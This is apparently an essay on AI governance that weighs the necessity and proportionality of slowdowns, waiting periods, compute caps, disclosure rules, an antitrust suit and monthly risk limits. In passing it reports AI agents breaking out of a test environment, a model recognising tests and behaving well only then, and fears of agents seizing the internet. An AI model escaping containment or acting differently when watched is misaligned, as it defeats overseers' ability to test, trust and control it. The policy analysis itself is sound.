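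The objection about evidence is stronger. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then usually assess it only for intended use under specified conditions. An assessment that assumed OpenAI's agents would stay inside their test environment would have missed the danger of the July break-in. Long doubts that anyone can yet say how to apply these methods to advanced AI.

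The problem is worse when models recognise tests. OpenAI's Astra did so about half the time. Suppose a dangerous model recognises half its tests, behaves well on those and fails the rest, while a safe model passes every test. An assessor who began with even odds should be only 67% confident that a model is safe after it passes once. Seven passes would raise that above 99% if the model's chance of recognising each test were independent of the others, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others of the same kind.

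Companies can also tailor what they submit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use. thezvi can't see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

Westover expects that the weak evidence and the pressure to continue development will lead to approvals that mean little. Another objection is that assessments might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on what the rule requires when the evidence is inconclusive. Outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule that blocks only models shown to be dangerous would have allowed that release. Blocking every model not shown to be safe would have prevented it, but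 that rule is much harsher and could amount to an indefinite pause if nobody can yet prove that a capable model is safe.

As a stopgap, Westover prefers rules that don't require judging danger, such as a six-month wait before a new model may assist AI research, or a cap on research compute at 10% of a company's total at the end of 2026. These rules would slow harmless research too. Under Lazar's rule, that extra harm is justified only if they are sufficiently more likely to prevent a catastrophe than rules that do require judging danger. Current tests of danger are weak enough to make this plausible for a temporary measure, but the case would weaken as the tests improved.

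People on both sides of the argument support a waiting period. Amodei and Lifland want one required by law, and Kaplan also favours a delay before developers use a frontier model to build its successor. A waiting period requires no proof that a model is dangerous, and customers can use the model in the meantime.

Some sceptics think even this goes too far. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the necessary measures are usually more readily available and less sweeping than either side claims. Its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI and draw on their experience with environmental alarms. If escapes like the one in July result mainly from poor security, better security is the milder measure and a slowdown is unnecessary, but better security only postpones the problem if the escapes result from goals that models acquire in training.

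### Waiting for a failed test

A conditional measure takes effect only when something happens, such as a model failing a safety test. The case for waiting rests on four premises:

1. Tests will reveal a danger before it causes serious harm.
2. Developers and governments will still be able to stop at that point.
3. Time gained close to the danger is more useful than time gained earlier.
4. A restriction that starts earlier would cost a lot and prevent little.

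Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little supports the last two. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, which gives researchers something to study, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The AI Futures Project would also rather gain time late than early.

The events of summer 2026 give mixed support to the other two. OpenAI's halts show that a company can stop quickly, but they followed a real attack, and the company later released Astra despite its testers' doubts. A failed test has little effect if the company that wants to sell the model decides how to respond.

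Westover compares the conditional approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. In other words, the plan works only if

time from failed test to serious harm > time to confirm the result, decide and stop

Faster progress shortens the warning a threshold gives. A threshold that would give six months' warning at one pace gives three if the pace doubles, as METR found it had at Anthropic. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take control of the entire internet. That leaves little time to draft a law, so even a conditional restriction has to be enacted well before it is needed.

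Waiting also makes an agreement with other countries harder to reach. Westover argues that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now visibly gives something up. The AI Futures Project adds that a government might change its mind before the agreed milestone, or that experts might not agree that the milestone had been reached until AI had passed a more dangerous one. Some of its members think slowing down sharply today would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them want to try moderate limits immediately, so that officials know how to impose stricter ones.

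### The closing window

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives another reason not to wait, which is that governments may lose the power to restrain AI. The argument has five premises:

1. Governments may one day conclude that further AI development is too dangerous.
2. They could then restrain it only if they could find the chips, if dangerous models still took large clusters to train, and if no such model were already in circulation.
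3. Present trends are undermining these conditions, and some of the losses would be nearly impossible to reverse.
4. Nobody will get a clear warning before the point of no return.
5. Governments can preserve the option now at a fairly small cost.

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These are some of them:

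| What could go wrong | Can governments reverse it? | What they could do now |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places nobody tracks | With difficulty | Record where chips are and build location tracking into new ones |
| More countries learn to make AI chips | With difficulty | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines |
| Better methods make small clusters sufficient | Almost impossible | Track AI progress, so that restrictions can start in time |
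| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Require reports on capabilities and incidents |
| States refuse to let rivals verify compliance | Yes | Begin exchanging information with China |

Creating a dangerous model matters so much because using a model takes far less hardware than training it. Developers also make many copies of the weights during training, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copy remained.

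How fast the window closes depends on algorithmic efficiency, for which Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. After t years of such gains, a cluster of 16 could do it in the same time when

t = ln(100,000 / 16) / ln(yearly gain)

That is about eight years at the lowest estimate and two at the highest. Governments would lose control of training earlier, because they would struggle to find clusters of a few hundred chips.

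The premise about burden is the easiest to dispute. Sharing information with China or protecting whistleblowers would impose little burden. But Barnett would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power instead, and would require chips to prove their location in order to work. Those rules would affect universities and small companies immediately, even if governments never imposed a halt, so the necessity of each measure needs to be assessed separately.

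Barnett's recommendations would not themselves halt AI development, so a government could follow them and still make restrictions conditional on a failed test. Conditional restrictions do conflict directly with Westover's demand for a slowdown now.

Several kinds of evidence would help settle that conflict. Researchers could deliberately train some models to be dangerous and measure how often auditors catch them without being told which they are. A high detection rate, including for models that recognise when they are being tested, would support waiting. Companies could rehearse an emergency stop and measure how long it takes. The case for acting early would be stronger if efficiency were rising towards the upper end of Barnett's range, or if a growing number of chips went missing from official records. It would be weaker if progress slowed or still required huge clusters several years from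 now. None of this evidence would show exactly where the point of no return lies, and that uncertainty is Barnett's reason for caution. But uncertainty alone can't justify every early measure, because it would equally support a ruinously expensive one.

### Five conditions for low-regret measures

The Institute for Progress has a practical way to choose early measures under this kind of uncertainty. Fist and colleagues set five conditions that any intervention should meet, and offer 23 recommendations that they think do so. Their first is that leading AI companies voluntarily publish information about the science of AI progress, how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks, and the principles they train their models to follow. The table applies the five conditions to it:

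| Condition | Does voluntary disclosure meet it? |
|---|---|
| Target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Partly, since it also covers AI science in general |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Yes |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely | Probably |
| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Doubtful |
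| Avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | Yes, since it creates none |

It hardly matters that disclosure fits the targeting condition poorly, because publishing information about harmless research doesn't restrict that research. The burden on developers also looks modest, since OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020 and Anthropic has already published some figures on its automated research. Outside scientists would benefit from such information even if AI never automated AI research.

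Voluntary publication can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. McCandlish admits that publishing Anthropic's training compute hurts the company competitively, and a rival that publishes nothing avoids that harm while learning from Anthropic's figures. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical information already, and they would let companies keep recent breakthroughs secret. That reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it. A legal duty to publish would spread the burden evenly, but they recommend one only for risk management, incident reports and the principles that models are trained to follow, not for AI science or companies' progress in automating research.

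The five conditions limit the harm a measure may do but don't require it to work. The recommendation would do well on most of these conditions even if a company published flattering figures that nobody could check. Lazar's rule adds a comparison with other options, which the conditions lack. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would intrude more on companies, but they would give outsiders better reason to trust the figures. Voluntary figures may be enough if the aim is to inform public debate. But officials who might later have to enforce a limit on research compute need verified figures, so voluntary disclosure is not a milder way to meet their needs.

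## Proportionality: weighing what is gained against what is lost

A measure can pass the necessity test and still do more harm than its benefits justify. Suppose someone can avoid a painful pinch only by killing the attacker. Killing is necessary, because nothing milder would work, but grossly disproportionate, so the victim has to put up with the pinch. Necessity compares a measure with other ways of achieving the same aim, while proportionality compares the good the measure does with the harm it does, both measured against what would happen if nobody acted.

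### Which goods and harms count

Philosophers have worked out the idea in detail for war. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka (2005) asks which goods count in favour of a war, which harms count against it, and how to weigh them. He gives the example of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. NATO had a just cause for defending the country, but most people think this would have been terribly wrong because it risked a nuclear war. The same reasoning counts heavily against bombing a nuclear power's data centres.

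He counts only the goods that belong to the war's just aims, so a war that would also end a recession is no easier to justify, because economic gains can't justify killing. Once a state has sufficient reason to fight, some further aims count too, such as disarming the aggressor. He places no such restriction on harms, so damage to the economy or to scientific research counts against a war, even though benefits of the same kind don't count for it.

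This strictness suits strikes on AI projects, which may kill people. It is less convincing for a limit on research compute, since legislators who regulate an industry usually count side benefits, such as cheaper electricity near data centres. But a law that its sponsors present as protection against catastrophe should be worth having for that protection.

Hurka finds it harder to judge harms that result from someone else's wrongful choice. Critics of the sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War said they caused the deaths of 500,000 children, while defenders blamed Saddam Hussein, who could have prevented many of them. If another person's wrongdoing always removed responsibility, NATO could have ignored the risk of nuclear war in 1968, which Hurka finds very hard to accept. But he also doubts that the deaths of suicide bombers should count fully against the country they attack, and he leaves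 the question open. The question matters for AI because a slowdown in one country might let a careless developer elsewhere take the lead. A government that foresees this can't ignore it merely because the other developer would be to blame.

Hurka also treats the chance of success as part of proportionality. A war with almost no chance of achieving its aims does harm for almost no expected good. By the same reasoning, a symbolic restriction that burdens anyone is disproportionate unless it does some other good that counts toward proportionality.

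### The test in European law

Proportionality is binding on regulators in the European Union. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions a measure must meet. It must be suitable, meaning at least minimally effective for a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would be equally effective; and balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. The word "clearly" gives regulators the benefit of the doubt, and courts allow them some discretion when the evidence is complex.

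Several members of the team work at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU AI Act. They apply the test to a duty that took effect in August 2025, when developers of the most advanced general-purpose models had to begin evaluating them for large-scale risks. One such risk is that a criminal could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways to test for it:

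| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit planted flaws after seeing the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Carry out varied tasks in conditions closer to those of real security work | Higher |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more diverse set of flaws | Apparently the highest |

None of these evaluations makes the others unnecessary. The more expensive ones provide information that the cheaper ones can't, so choosing between them means weighing that information against its cost. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, since a model that fails even this simplified test is unlikely to succeed against real software. The regulator would require a more expensive evaluation only if the model did well or there were other signs of danger. It would also consider the developer's size, because the same test is a heavier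 burden on a small company.

Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a sound method for weighing the information from a test against its burden. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly finds that the EU has never presented a specific method of calculating risk for the Act as a whole. A test is much easier to justify than a cap or a delay, because most of its burden falls on the developer and ends when the test does.

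### A worked example

In its simplest form, the proportionality test for a restriction on AI is

fall in the probability of a harm × size of the harm > cost of the measure

Suppose that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and that each month of delay to dangerous AI lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points because safety researchers use the time. Each month of delay then prevents $100 billion of expected damage. Suppose that two measures would each cost $20 billion. One delays dangerous AI by three days, roughly what Lifland's model gives for Anthropic's six-week delay. The other delays it by three months, roughly what the model gives for a legal waiting period. The three-month measure prevents $300 billion of expected damage and is clearly proportionate. The three-day measure prevents only $10 billion, half its cost.

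All these numbers are invented, and the most disputed one is how far a month of extra time lowers the risk:

| Fall in risk for each month gained | Damage prevented by three days | Damage prevented by three months | Which measure is worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 percentage points | $0.5 billion | $15 billion | Neither |
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion | $300 billion | Only three months |
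| 1 percentage point | $100 billion | $3 trillion | Both |

The three-month measure is worthwhile if each month lowers the risk by more than about 0.007 percentage points. For the three-day measure, the threshold is 0.2 percentage points. People with different estimates of the reduction can therefore agree on whether a measure is worthwhile, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of its threshold.

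Limited restrictions on AI development often don't achieve their aims. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If that reduction were spread over the year or so that the group thinks China would need to catch up, the risk would fall by nearly three percentage points a month. Anyone who found those figures plausible would value even the three-day measure at almost $300 billion. President Trump considers fears of AI going rogue overblown, so he would presumably reject both measures.

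The calculation also assumes that time lowers risk by itself. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He told CBS News, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the probability of something bad happening is "very low" if companies build in the right way and "very high" if they don't. On this view, three months could be very valuable if developers used them to improve security and testing, but almost worthless if they only waited.

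Ethicists also disagree about whether harms and benefits should count equally. Hurka cites one writer who requires a war to do more good than harm, and another who would condemn a war only if it did a great deal more harm than good. His later paper, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), gives more weight to harms that an act directly causes than to its benefits. If the harms counted double, the three-month measure would still pass easily on the middle estimate of risk. The weighting matters much less here than the estimate of risk, which varies 200-fold in the table.

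### When nobody knows the probability

When probabilities are unknown, one option is to use the best available guess. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, but it notes that METR's existing risk report, for which companies already give access voluntarily, contains no numerical estimate. Averaging guesses may also make them look more precise than they are.

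Another approach is the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle is binding in EU administrative law. Mougan and colleagues reconcile it with proportionality by having evaluators run more demanding tests until they are confident enough about the risk. This works only if evaluators can become that confident, and the outside testers of OpenAI's Astra never did.

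The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, because regulation creates risks too. Continued development might cause a catastrophe, but a slowdown might delay a cure or give a reckless rival the lead, and nobody can prove that either course is safe. This objection largely doesn't apply to the Rio version, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. For the same reason, the Rio version is little help in deciding how much to restrict.

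The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, under which decision-makers should avoid the worst realistic outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives to caution could end in disaster, and they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. AI fits the last condition badly because its possible benefits are enormous. A temporary restriction fits that condition better than a permanent ban because it postpones most of those benefits instead of giving them up.

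A decision-maker could instead minimize the greatest possible regret. If the lowest estimate in the table is right, adopting the three-month measure wastes $5 billion. If the highest is right, rejecting it forgoes nearly $3 trillion, so this rule favours adopting it. The rule also favours the three-day measure, because the greatest regret is about $20 billion from adopting it and $80 billion from rejecting it. In both cases the result depends on the most alarming estimate. An opponent could reverse it by adding a scenario in which the delay itself leads to a disaster.

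Part of the dispute about pacing is over how far AI can automate and accelerate research, and Fist and Khan suggest a way for people to agree on a policy without settling that question. The law would apply only above a carefully chosen level of automation. Sceptics who expect AI never to reach that level could accept the law, expecting to lose little, while people who expect AI to reach it soon would get a restriction when it mattered. The sceptics would still have to pay for the monitoring, and the compromise works only if the threshold gives enough warning.

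### Benefits postponed

The most serious cost that critics and supporters of pacing both recognise is that people will wait longer for what AI could do for them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The gains and losses from delaying AI can both be counted in lives, which avoids having to put a price on them. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month's delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a month's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, or one in 16,000. That threshold is low, but many sceptics would deny that a month's delay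 reaches it. Counting future generations as well would strengthen the case for caution.

Fist and Khan reply that slowing one kind of research needn't slow innovation as a whole. Companies could move staff and chips to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and help more people use existing AI. This would reduce the loss, though it would not help a patient whose treatment depended on a more capable model.

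A delay that developers quickly make up for also postpones few benefits. If lost benefits were the only harm, the three-day measure in the example would therefore do less harm than the three-month one. It is a poor choice only because the total burden of both measures in the example is the same. That could happen if a government had to pay for inspectors and reorganise the work of a whole industry to gain three days.

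### Locked-in leaders, inspections and rivals

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the current leaders. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an Emirati-backed group whose model he estimates is about six months behind the best. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he predicts that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says that a blanket slowdown arranged privately between companies would favour those that already have the most chips, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, expects that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leader or go out of business.

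Someone writing for Anthropic on X, in a post archived by The Code, replies that the company wants to slow only the best models and leave those catching up unrestricted. The post cites California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. Such a rule would let Bellamy's institute gain on the leaders, so the objection is much stronger against a universal freeze. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer.

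Inspection can itself do harm by exposing confidential information. Auditors with the access of an employee would see a company's most valuable secrets, and devices that record traffic inside data centres could expose what customers do with a model. The AI Futures Project suggests cryptographic proofs that would reveal only whether a company had complied, and AI auditors whose memories inspectors could erase after each check. These tools would reduce the exposure, but governments and companies still have to develop some of them, and an AI auditor would itself have to be trustworthy.

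The loss of ground to rivals is harder to put into the inequality, because it doesn't grow steadily with time. An American slowdown that uses up a third of the lead over China may do little harm to security, but one that uses up the whole lead could do a great deal. NPR quotes Trump as saying that China is the only one happy about fears of rogue AI. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants to avoid the loss by negotiating a joint freeze with China. The AI Futures Project proposes letting American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, which would limit the loss as long as officials notice in time.

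### The consumers' antitrust suit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions.

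*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked documents. Amodei proposed coordination on September 12 and wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The heads of the other companies expressed agreement the same day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

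The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

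Three months before the suit, Felstead described the legal danger in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including many that limit output, and a joint pause could fall into this group. Even if a court did weigh the effects, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978, when an engineering association claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

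The suit is therefore a poor test of proportionality, since a court could find a slowdown illegal without asking how much danger it averted. The alleged loss to each subscriber is small compared with the possible harms on either side of the debate. Felstead is more concerned that fear of long and expensive litigation will discourage useful cooperation. A law that ordered every frontier developer to stop at the same capability threshold would largely remove the problem, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

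### A risk limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on risk would put a form of proportionality into law. Its example limit is roughly 1% a month for each company, which the group calls "enormously high" compared with the one-in-a-billion hourly limit in American aviation. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 14,000 times the aviation rate, and the outcome at risk is far worse than a plane crash.

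The two limits are based on different alternatives. Aviation regulators can demand a very low risk because a plane that fails the standard stays on the ground. The AI Futures Project based its example on what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. A 40% chance of takeover is a huge improvement on 75%, but it is still a huge imposition, compared with not building the technology, on billions of people who never agreed to it.

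If a takeover would kill everyone, a 1% monthly chance of one means an expected loss of 80 million lives a month for each company. That is 160 times the 500,000 lives a month that AI might save in the earlier example. A limit that allows this much risk can be proportionate only if stricter ones would fail, for instance because other countries would build the same systems with less care. The group accepts this and would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules.

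A monthly limit on risk also has to account for how long the danger lasts. If three companies each carry a 1% risk a month, stretching the dangerous period from 18 months to 36 would raise the total risk from about 42% to 66%, so a slowdown would make a catastrophe more likely unless the monthly risk also fell. To keep the total at 40% over 36 months, each company's monthly limit would have to be about 0.47%, but an assessor who can't tell whether a model is safe can hardly distinguish that from 1%. The group expects the risk to be lower in the early months than later, so it would set the limit above the average in the most dangerous months. It would also set separate limits for lesser catastrophes.

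### Why a narrower measure can be worse

Legislators often try to make a restriction more proportionate by narrowing it. This lowers the cost, but it can lower the effect much faster.

Suppose a law slows five leading companies and costs $20 billion, made up of $5 billion for inspectors and $3 billion for each company. It delays a dangerous milestone by three months and prevents $300 billion of expected damage, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Legislators then exempt one company that is ten days behind the leader. The cost falls to $17 billion, but the exempt company can now reach the milestone after a delay of only ten days, so the law prevents only about $33 billion of expected damage. If the company were less than about five days behind, the law would cost more than the damage it prevented.

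Shortening a measure can have a similar effect. If researchers need two months to finish a monitoring system, a one-month delay may sacrifice half as much as a two-month delay and achieve nothing. It could still pass the necessity test, because there may be no milder way to gain a month. The test can rule out a heavier measure that gains no more, but it can't establish that a month is worth having.

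Legal caution creates the same tension. Felstead finds that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a joint pause more likely to hold also help to prove an illegal agreement. A company that pauses alone runs almost no antitrust risk but achieves little. Amodei would accept an agreement with China without ironclad verification only if it were limited enough that cheating wouldn't be "militarily existential". An agreement that limited may also do little to reduce the danger.

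Narrowing a restriction works well when the part removed contributed little to its effect. The law in the example could exempt Bellamy's institute, which is six months behind the leaders, and still delay the milestone by three months. If the law imposed a much longer delay, the exemption would shorten it, because the institute would reach the milestone while the leaders were still waiting.
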